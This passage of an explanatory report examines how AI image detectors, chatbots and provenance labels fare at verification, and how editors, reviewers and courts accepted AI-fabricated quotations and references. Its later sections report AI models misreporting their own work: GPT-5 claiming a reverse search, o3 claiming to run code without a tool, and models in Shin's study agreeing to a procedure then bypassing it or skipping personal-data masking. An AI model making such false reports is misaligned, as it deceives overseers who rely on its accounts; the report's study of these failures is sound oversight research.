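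Hive and Sightengine rejected no authentic images, but they also flagged the fewest edits. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that its base model is meant for fully generated or heavily edited images. AI or Not caught every misleading edit but also flagged 13 of the 15 cosmetic ones, so an editor who saw only its verdict couldn't tell whether somebody had brightened the picture or added an explosion.

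War photography may be unusually hard for these tools. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing, compression, high contrast, blur and odd lighting can make a real image look synthetic, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The audit also contains no images generated from scratch, which some tools detect much better. In Ali's test, Hive caught 84% of 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures and flagged none of 200 old photographs from Flickr.

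Yu and colleagues ran a much larger test on fakes that had actually circulated. They collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images for which a fact-checker, reporter or creator had documented the use of AI, and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. Ten dedicated detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The detector that did best on older test collections averaged 95% accuracy on those but 61% on this one.

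Small edits were the hardest to detect. The collection includes 20 edited pictures whose originals are known, and for 17 of them, most of the models tested accepted both versions as authentic. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that a property owner presented as proof of having cleared a fire hazard, and no model correctly distinguished the edited version from the original.

### Chatbots as verifiers

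Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven chatbots in August 2025: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It gave each one ten authentic news photographs from major agencies and asked whether each picture was real and where it came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one real photograph AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

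Most of these chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of searching with the picture itself, which explains many of the errors. Grok said a picture of a flood in Valencia, Spain, showed Venice because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated partly because a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets. An editor would find that persuasive if the search had taken place as described. Copilot invented a whole report, with metadata and copyright records, that credited a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

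Other tests found the opposite error, with AI tools accepting AI-generated images as real. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), by AFP's fact-checkers, describes two cases. Google's AI Mode accepted a picture of Elizaldy Co, a Filipino politician facing corruption charges, that a web developer had made with Google's generator. Gemini and Copilot accepted a Gemini-made image of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. NewsGuard then tested chatbots on 20 fake Sora videos with the visible watermark removed. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated in 95% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, with refusals to answer counted as failures. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests.

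In a longer trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 neutral questions about the claims it was checking, just before publishing each fact-check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Most of the errors on AI images were false acceptances, as expected when most of the claims are false. In at least one false rejection, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

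Google objected that these were outdated models on a developer channel, and said that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact's articles were online, so its chatbot could have found the answers there. That is useful to readers, but much less useful to fact-checkers, who have to work out the answer before anyone has published it. OpenAI's objection is stronger. Full Fact gave the models links to social media posts rather than the pictures, so some errors may have occurred because the models never received the image.

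Chatbots have improved since. On average, the eight that Yu and colleagues tested caught 52% of the circulated fakes and wrongly rejected 5.6% of the photographs, both better than the dedicated detectors. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, catching 60% and wrongly rejecting 1.6%.

The chatbots seem to catch fakes largely by using context. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that wildfire. When the researchers cropped 12 posts to remove both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, the chatbots' catch rate fell by 45 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol rejected one post because of its Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage. Every fake in the collection also had a documented explanation somewhere, which may have been in some models' training data, but a brand-new picture would have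 no such explanation.

| Test | Date | Chatbots | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | August 2025 | ChatGPT (two versions), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot | 10 real photographs | 5% of answers fully right |
| Eugenio and colleagues | November 2025 | Google AI Mode, Gemini, Copilot | Two AI images | Both accepted |
| Chomnalez and Marchl | January 2026 | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini | 20 Sora videos without watermarks | 78–95% failure |
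| Tan and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-VL | 200 real and 1,200 AI images | No real images rejected; most of the best fakes accepted |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 | Claims under investigation | 39 major errors, total unknown |
| Yu and colleagues | October 2026 | Eight, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6-sol | 600 fakes, 638 photographs | 52% of fakes caught, 5.6% of photographs rejected |

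The chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested seemed perfect at recognizing real images, but they detected an average of only 5.9% of fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Their judgment that an image is real is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

### Real pictures and false forensics

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for an Iranian state-affiliated news agency, and newspapers including *The Guardian* published the pictures. Soon afterwards an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist said the photographs were very likely AI-generated, and posted "heatmaps" of them along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT.

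Heatmaps in image forensics normally highlight the parts of a picture that look irregular, but *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes heatmaps that appear to be fabricated. One expert they consulted noted that the coloured areas didn't correspond to any meaningful flaw. Another thought the heatmaps were AI-made and pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map".

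Kouchari posted his original files beside the heavily processed versions that newspapers had received. He wrote that he didn't expect this to convince anyone, and later deleted the post. Stronger evidence already existed, because a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene from another position seconds later. Abaca distributed both men's pictures, but it also distributed the SalamPix fakes. An editor who distrusted everything from Abaca because of those fakes would have rejected these pictures too.

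In a second case, an X account calling itself a research institute used real software but a useless method. It ran "error level analysis" on a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. This technique compresses an image again and maps how much each area changes, so it is extremely sensitive to earlier compression. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons. Its thread still had more than 600,000 views.

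A detection tool can contribute to the same problem, as happened with Benjamin Netanyahu's café video. After a press conference on 12 March, social media users claimed that a blurry still showed the Israeli prime minister with six fingers, and concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. The apparent sixth finger was a bulge in his palm. The users had relied on an outdated test for fakes to reject a real video, the reverse of the mistake van Ess's fact-checker made. Netanyahu replied on 15 March with a video from a Jerusalem café in which he held up both hands. Hive's tool rated this video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and users circulated the result as proof. Grok's response called the café video a deepfake and stated that it was "100% sure", according to NDTV (2026).

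The most convincing evidence that the video was authentic came from outside it. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) compared the room with earlier footage of the café and found matching beams and shelves. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit. Forensic analysis mostly supported the video's authenticity. The company GetReal found no signs of AI, though two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that three expert teams working with WITNESS judged the video very likely authentic and thought the blurred background and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode. NewsGuard similarly suspects that a filter or light edit caused Hive's error.

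A technical verdict can persuade people who would ignore a plain denial. If Netanyahu's opponents simply said that the video was fake, listeners would know that they had a motive, but a percentage from a machine seems impartial. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that machine verification "feels more objective than human judgment". A figure like 96.9% also looks like a measurement, a heatmap appears to show where the evidence is, and few viewers know enough about forensics to object. Explaining why a result is wrong takes several paragraphs about compression, which spread less easily than a screenshot.

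Confirmation bias probably contributes too. anlen and Alimardani argue that the heatmaps only had to support what people already suspected about state-affiliated photographers. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, saw people move to a new "clue" whenever someone refuted the last one. These observations come from people who followed the cases, but nobody measured how many viewers would have believed the accusation without the technical evidence.

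### What a provenance label proves

Provenance labels avoid the guesswork of detection by recording an item's history from the start. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the labels go by the name Content Credentials. They work as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about the item, such as the device, the edits and any use of AI.
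2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and includes this in the manifest. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate ties the key to the signer, for example a camera maker.
4. The recipient's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the picture or the statements since the signing, the check should fail.

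A successful check therefore shows who signed the statements and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed, but not that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that the check ignores any bits in an "exclusion range". In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider cameras that work offline too insecure for high confidence unless their hardware protects the signing key. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

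A picture's credentials stay valid even if its caption is false, for example if somebody posts a signed picture of a flood in Valencia as a flood in Porto. A signed photograph of a screen showing an AI image would also have valid credentials.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. In an image, the generator slightly alters many pixels in a pattern that a matching decoder can recognise even after moderate compression. Google's SynthID is the best-known system, and OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had also adopted SynthID. A detected watermark is strong evidence that a participating tool made or altered the item but, as with the Afghan earthquake images, it doesn't show how much the tool altered.

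Someone can also misuse a label to discredit a real picture, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. For example, a person could put an authentic photograph through an AI tool that changes a trivial detail and adds a label, then present the label as proof that the whole scene is synthetic. The Microsoft report recommends showing viewers which parts of the picture were edited.

### How labels get lost

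Signed metadata is easy to lose because it sits beside the picture in the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads as ways it gets stripped. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere could also remove it. Watermarks last longer, but EBU (2026) found that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

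Ali checked 200 GPT-Image-2 images posted on X, and none still had Content Credentials. He found a SynthID watermark in 36 of them and in none of 200 real photographs. The earliest watermarked image was posted on 25 April 2026. Of the 55 images posted from that day on, 19 had no detectable watermark. OpenAI may still have been introducing the system, or the watermark may not have survived.

Audits of social media platforms have found large gaps:

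- In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.
- In the same month The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms. All eight stripped its Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, inside a description that viewers had to open.
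- In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 items. In Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest reached 67%, YouTube about 50% and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

Four of the five platforms had improved, but a reader still can't conclude much from a missing label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-made and none of the real ones has an AI label. If the platform labels 67% of the AI images, 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures (3.5%) are AI-made. At Instagram's rate, about 86 of 986 (8.7%) would be, only slightly below the 10% among all the pictures. The auditors also didn't try to hide that their images were AI-made, whereas someone trying to deceive people would strip the label or use a generator that doesn't add one.

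A missing label does not show that a picture is fake either, because few cameras add Content Credentials and few platforms keep them. Poynter (2026) hopes that their absence will one day make audiences sceptical. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this would require people to label everything, real or synthetic, and a wide range of websites to preserve the labels. Until then, treating unlabelled pictures as suspect would mostly penalise witnesses with ordinary phones.

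None of these audits covered picture agencies, an obvious place to start. anlen and Alimardani suggest requiring basic credentials there. Signed originals would have helped Kouchari. A dishonest supplier can sign a fake, so signing would have done less against SalamPix unless the agencies had also asked who signed the files.

New laws may reduce the losses. On 2 August 2026, California and the EU introduced duties for AI companies, including a duty to provide public detectors for their own content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an audit with WITNESS, examined 13 companies that month. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that identified every test image from its own generator. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to keep standard provenance data where technically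 feasible.

A provenance label helps only if someone notices it. ZDF's editors approved a clip with a visible Sora watermark. In NewsGuard's test, Grok attributed a watermarked fake to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

### When a second tool adds evidence

Despite these failures, the tools are still worth using. A SynthID check takes seconds and exposed fakes that several newsrooms had published. A high detection score is a good reason to start looking for the photographer, and a chatbot may recognise a type of road sign that the verifier doesn't know. But the results deserve different weight, because a detected watermark can nearly settle whether AI was involved, while a detection score only changes the probability and a chatbot's explanation is a lead to check. A result of "no AI detected" is weak evidence in all three cases. Journalists in the role-play experiments tended to rely on a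 tool most when they had little else to go on.

Running a second detection tool helps more when the two tools make different mistakes. Suppose a tool flags 80% of fakes and 10% of real pictures, and 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake. It flags 40 fakes and 95 real pictures, so a flagged picture has a 30% chance of being fake. If a second tool is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, it also flags 32 of those 40 fakes but only about 10 of the 95 real pictures. A picture flagged by both then has a 77% chance of being fake. But if the second tool is the same model under another brand name, it flags all 135 pictures again, and the chance stays at 30%.

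Real tools fall between these extremes. Ali compared five methods, including Hive and SynthID, on 400 images. Requiring two methods to flag an image, rather than one, cut the share of real photographs flagged from 28% to 2%, while the share of AI images caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. This is encouraging, but less dramatic than it looks, because relying on any single flag from five methods is a poor rule, and Hive alone flagged no real photographs. All the AI images also came from one generator.

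Chatbots' errors are much less independent. All four chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested missed the same 38.8% of fakes. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have missed only 9.9% in common. Asking three more chatbots after the first has classified a picture as real therefore adds little.

A second result adds no new evidence if both tools look for the same SynthID watermark, or if two chatbots rely on the same article. Two detectors given the same compressed screenshot may both react to the compression, so finding a better copy would help more than running another detector.

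A different kind of check is more promising. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of 94 fakes that all ten of Yu and colleagues' dedicated detectors missed. But flagging a picture whenever either of two systems flagged it often wrongly rejected too many real ones. Adding a dedicated detector to a chatbot in this way improved overall accuracy in only 35 of 80 combinations.

In Tan and colleagues' study, untrained people made errors that were largely unrelated to the chatbots' errors. A human judgement is therefore a useful second opinion, provided the person makes it before seeing the machine's score.

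## AI-written text that editors, reviewers and courts accepted

Text is in one respect easier to check than a picture, because an editor can often verify a quotation or a court case in minutes by finding the speech or looking up the case. Professionals have still published invented quotations, accepted papers with invented references and signed a court order that relied on invented cases. Some had used an AI tool themselves, which made them overseers of its output. Others received AI-written text from somebody who hid its origin, which put them in much the same position as the editors who bought the SalamPix pictures.

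### Reporters who had used AI themselves

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent. A post attacking him by name had then appeared on the agent's website. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog, but at least one of them isn't there, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

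Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, explained the mistake in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had tried to extract exact quotations from the blog with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase and used it as Shambaugh's own words. He was ill with Covid and rushing to finish, and he didn't check the quotations against the blog.

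This is unusually direct evidence of time pressure, though it comes from the person at fault, and the illness may have mattered as much as the rush. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long, so Edwards could have searched it for each quotation in seconds. He may not have realised there was anything to check, because he had set out to collect exact quotations. His co-author trusted him to supply accurate ones and didn't check them.

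Readers noticed the error, and Shambaugh wrote on his blog that he had never said those words or spoken to Ars Technica. The site removed the article the same day. It later dismissed Edwards, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette.

The New York Times took longer to correct a similar mistake. On 14 April 2026 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as saying that politicians who had left his party were "turncoats" and should resign that night. According to the newspaper's editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the quotation was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views. In the real speech, he argued that voters should be able to petition to remove a member of parliament who switches parties.

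*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) includes an explanation obtained from the newspaper. The reporter, who headed its Canadian bureau, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations from a transcript. The day after publication, a reader who couldn't find the quotation in Poilievre's March speeches asked about it on the social network Bluesky. The correction came 16 days later. The Times explained that the reporter didn't regularly use Bluesky. It also reminded its freelance contributors of its rules, according to Columbia Journalism Review, although a bureau chief had made this mistake.

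In both cases, the reporter left a step in the provenance record unchecked. Neither would have learned anything new from an "AI-generated" label, since both knew they had used AI. They needed to open the original, and the Times reporter had a link to it. Confirmation bias may have contributed, because many people would expect a furious remark about defectors from a party leader who has just lost some, but this is a guess about the reporter's thinking.

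An AI tool can also produce quotations when it has nothing to quote from. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs from an article because they contained invented experts and quotations. According to Tobitt's list, the tool was meant to summarise expert comments from an earlier article, but that article was missing from the material. An editor who read only the summary would have had no sign that the article was missing.

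In one case on the list, somebody checked a writer's whole output. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, wrote a blog about journalism and used chatbots to summarise reports for it. An *NRC* journalist found quotations that could not be verified in 15 of 53 posts, or 28%. Vandermeersch had already discovered invented quotations in two articles in late 2025 and had not corrected them. He had decades of experience, but apparently no editor reviewed his posts before publication.

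### Writers who did not exist

In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) found that at least six publications had run articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist. The editors who published them did not know that they might be judging AI output. Most of the articles quoted named people whom Tobitt could not trace. *Wired* had published a feature about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft, and *Business Insider* had published two personal essays about work and motherhood.

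*Wired*'s editors noticed nothing alarming before they published the story, and the writer responded promptly to their notes. They became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details their payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque, Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. An editor then ran the story through two detection tools, and both classified it as likely human-written. *Wired* concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after examining its details more closely and corresponding further with the writer. The magazine removed it two weeks after publication and admitted that it had skipped the full fact-check and senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

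Business Insider left its two essays online for about four months, then removed them within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's enquiry. By the end of a further investigation, it had removed 38 essays over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true.

Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine *Dispatch*, had alerted Press Gazette. Blanchard had offered him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with human remains. Furedi thought the pitch read like ChatGPT, but the stronger evidence was that he could find no such town and that Blanchard ignored his request to see the public records requests she had mentioned. Another editor caught her by accident, after making up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted. Blanchard promised to interview that person.

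Payment details also exposed a columnist at the *Mississippi Free Press*, whose invoice carried a different name. The editor then found that the writer's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-made. Payment systems usually need a name and an account that exist outside the conversation, which are harder to invent with a chatbot than a career is. But payment checks aren't reliable, and unpaid opinion pieces don't go through them. *Science* magazine paid £1,000 to someone impersonating the British journalist Caroline Williams. Its editors had communicated with the impostor only by email, and its staff discovered the deception three months after publication, when they saw the real Williams's warnings online.

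A writer's earlier bylines can mislead editors as much as a trusted picture agency can. The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* accepted an article from "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, because other Canadian publications had already printed his work. Its editor later described this as a "trust cascade" and regretted that his own magazine might have led others to trust Robson. One editor who had turned Blanchard down told Press Gazette that he might have believed her if he had seen her articles in well-known publications.

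### Peer reviewers and judges

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts taken from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire. A measuring tape at the top of the image showed their size. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, noticed that the numbers on the tape were not in the correct sequence.

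The authors retracted the report on 29 April. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) quotes the retraction notice, in which they admitted using an AI tool to move the ruler and said they hadn't known the journal's rules on altering images. One of them told Retraction Watch that they had only straightened a crooked ruler and changed nothing clinical. Even if that is true, the ruler was the reader's evidence of the casts' size. The journal presumably didn't know about the AI edit, but anyone who read the ruler could have seen the faulty numbers.

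Invented references provide better evidence than single scandals, because researchers have searched whole conferences for them instead of waiting for complaints. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a search of 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, ran the search and judged 100 references in 53 papers (1.1%) to be invented. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper.

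Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a much higher estimate, that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely invented references. The estimates probably differ mostly because the researchers required different levels of certainty before counting a reference as invented. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, only 30 of 464 suspicious references remained after a cautious manual check. Real references often contain mistakes, and databases don't list every real publication, so an automatic check that rejected every reference it couldn't match would wrongly reject many real ones.

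It is easier to establish that invented references are increasing than to establish exactly how common they are. *Testing Our Foundations* found three in the 2025 proceedings of the conference SIGCSE TS and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

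Some invented references would look convincing even to a specialist. One in the computing education study had a real title and the correct venue, but listed prominent researchers who hadn't written the paper. A reviewer could have exposed it by looking it up. But checking a paper with 50 references, at two minutes each, would take 100 minutes before the reviewer had considered the findings. Most reviewers probably never looked up the invented references, so the counts are weak evidence of how well reviewers recognise them.

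According to Naito, reviewers can keep up only if the number of items, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, does not exceed the time they have. If the total load grows by 30% a year and reviewers start at full capacity, doubling their number is enough for about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). The growth rate is an assumption, but Naito also cites evidence that review time matters. After promotions that reduce the hours patent examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things too, and this research wasn't about AI-written applications, but it supports the time-pressure explanation better than an editor's recollection of a busy night.

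In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up citations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the best-known American example, in which lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing six non-existent cases that a chatbot had generated. The airline couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers in 2023.

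The trial court in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce dispute, issued an order prepared by the husband's lawyer that relied on two non-existent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that generative AI had produced the citations. Even if the trial judge had no idea that AI was involved, looking up the two cases would have exposed the problem.

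### Which errors come to light

These cases became public because somebody knew enough to notice the error and had a reason to object. Shambaugh recognised that the words weren't his, and the wife in Georgia stood to lose her case. When a source is invented, there is no misquoted person to object, and few people will search for the origin of a dull sentence attributed to a minor official. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent quotations attributed to real, living people and mistakes at prominent outlets.

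As with the news corrections, successful checks are mostly missing from this evidence. Press Gazette's reports on Blanchard mention four editors who rejected her, compared with at least six publications that accepted her. The four came forward voluntarily, and other editors may have just deleted her emails.

Ibrahim and colleagues used three AI models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and looked for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did the number of reported incidents of all kinds. The rise may mean that more people use AI and report its failures, even if each person checks as carefully as before.

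### When an AI system reports its own work

Quotations and references describe things outside the AI system, so an overseer can look for the original. A statement such as "I ran the tests" is harder to check because the event, if it happened at all, happened inside the system's own session. GPT-5's claim of a "thorough reverse search" for the photograph from Gaza was one such statement.

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Asked for a prime number, the model claimed to have found it by running a Python program, although it had no tool for running code. In August 2025 OpenAI published a test in which it removed the images from questions about pictures. o3 still answered confidently in 86.7% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in 9%. Better training can evidently make such answers much less common, but an overseer can't tell from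 a confident answer whether the model had any basis for it.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models promised with what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. Shin wanted them to open the files individually, but they could also use a tool that handled them in one batch. The software that ran the tools logged every use. Under the default wording, no model followed Shin's procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it each time.

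Small changes greatly improved compliance. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of sessions, though GPT-4o never complied. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to about 75%. A single correction during the session worked in all 30 attempts, so a user who noticed the shortcut could usually stop it. These models were well behind the best ones available by late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

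Shin then tested whether people would notice by asking ten non-experts to classify 29 sessions from the text, without the logs. Shin excluded one rater from the main result because that person had information about the tools. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of the sessions, and the majority of the other nine raters recognised none of them. Agreement among raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13.

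The zero means that the raters' majority verdict wrongly rejected all 15 compliant sessions. Suspicious raters who hardly ever answered "compliant" would get the same result, however well they spotted false claims. The sample is also very small. A majority that could recognise one compliant session in five would still miss all 15 about 3.5% of the time.

Six AI models judging the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. Automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate on the simpler question of whether the model had complied.

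Shin argues that no reader, human or AI, can detect this kind of false report from text alone. He bases this on the data processing inequality, a theorem that analysing a message can't add information about the thing it describes. If *y* is the text and *b* is what the model did, a reader can at best estimate E[*b* | *y*], the average behaviour behind such texts. The reader can't determine the remainder, *b* − E[*b* | *y*], from the text.

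The theorem is correct, but it only limits readers to the information in the text, which is sometimes a lot. Suppose 90% of the reports that quote a detail from every file are honest, and 20% of the vague ones are. A reader who accepts the detailed reports and rejects the vague ones will usually be right. The AI judges' modest success suggests that Shin's texts contained some clues, so judging by text is better described as unreliable than as impossible.

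An overseer can also prepare a test by planting errors, as Shin did in the benchmark's files. A model that hasn't read the files is likely to miss the errors. The made-up source that Blanchard promised to interview worked the same way, though nobody had planted it as a test.

### Reports, logs and repeated work

A log is stronger evidence than a report because the software that runs the tools writes the log, so the model can't add a step just by claiming it happened. For Shin's main task, an overseer would only need to count how many times the model opened a file, and a short program could do that faster than a person could read the report. This resembles lateral reading, where leaving the page was quicker and more accurate than studying it.

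A model can open all 50 files and misunderstand every one, and the log would show no problem. Repeating the work is a better way to find that kind of mistake. A programmer who reruns the tests learns whether they pass now without relying on the agent's report, although they may be the wrong tests.

Someone who repeats the work can also miss a skipped step if skipping it didn't change the result. In another of Shin's tasks, models had to find and mask personal information before analysing a file. They skipped this step in 96% of sessions, even though they had no batch tool to encourage it. The final analysis could be correct even if the model had exposed somebody's medical details, and only the log would show the exposure.

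### Human checks at fixed points

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether human checks could keep bad AI-assisted research from going forward. Their AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced social science studies from four datasets. In one version of the system, AI handled every stage without a human decision. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the work at three points:

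1. the research question, before seeing any results
2. the method for establishing cause and effect, before seeing the final estimates
3. publication

Three expert reviewers judged the output without being told which version had produced it. They found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the automatic version and 16 of 100 runs of the version with checks. Invented references or other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the automatic version's failures and three of the checked version's.

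The second version had both fixed code and human checks, so the comparison changed two things at once. Zhu and colleagues separated them in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | With human checks | Without human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over both kinds of code, human checks reduced failures from 52.5% to 32.5%. That reduction would be useful, but with 40 runs on each side it could be due to chance. Fixed code had an effect at least as large, so the drop from 72% to 16% shouldn't be credited to human checks alone.

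Zhu and colleagues also counted failures in a way that favours the checks. If the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, they counted the run as a success because the flaw had gone no further. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with checks lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs were therefore not counted, presumably mostly because a researcher had stopped them. Counting failures this way is a sensible measure of containment, but a researcher who rejected everything would have had a failure rate of zero. Reviewers could also tell which version had produced a record that ended in a refusal, so they can't have been completely blind.

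In one run, the AI system proposed to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. This method assumes that the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began. Fixed code that the AI hadn't written tested this assumption and found a clear difference, but the AI's early drafts understated the problem and suggested ways around it. The researcher, who also had the test result, refused to approve publication, but might well have approved it with only the early drafts to read.

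The checks were probably easier than most everyday oversight because they came at fixed points and the researchers were free to say no. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long the researchers spent on each decision, so the experiment can't show how well the checks would work for someone who had to approve many studies in a short time.

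## Experiments on people judging AI answers that sound right

People who rate a chatbot's answers often have only a few minutes and nothing but the answer to go on. In two experiments from 2025, people who checked a model's answers were right no more often than if they had accepted every answer unread.

### How ratings can reward the look of a right answer

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

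1. People score a model's answers or pick the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Wen and colleagues distinguish true correctness, human approval, and a trained proxy, which is the reward model's score. This score imitates the approval of raters with limited time. Establishing true correctness takes careful people with no time limit or, if the answer is a program, a thorough set of tests.

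Training raises the proxy directly, and raises the other two only to the extent that they correlate with it. If raters tend to believe a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will probably score such answers highly too, and the chatbot will produce more of them.

Approval depends on correctness and on how raters treat wrong answers:

approval = correctness × share of right answers approved + (1 − correctness) × share of wrong answers approved

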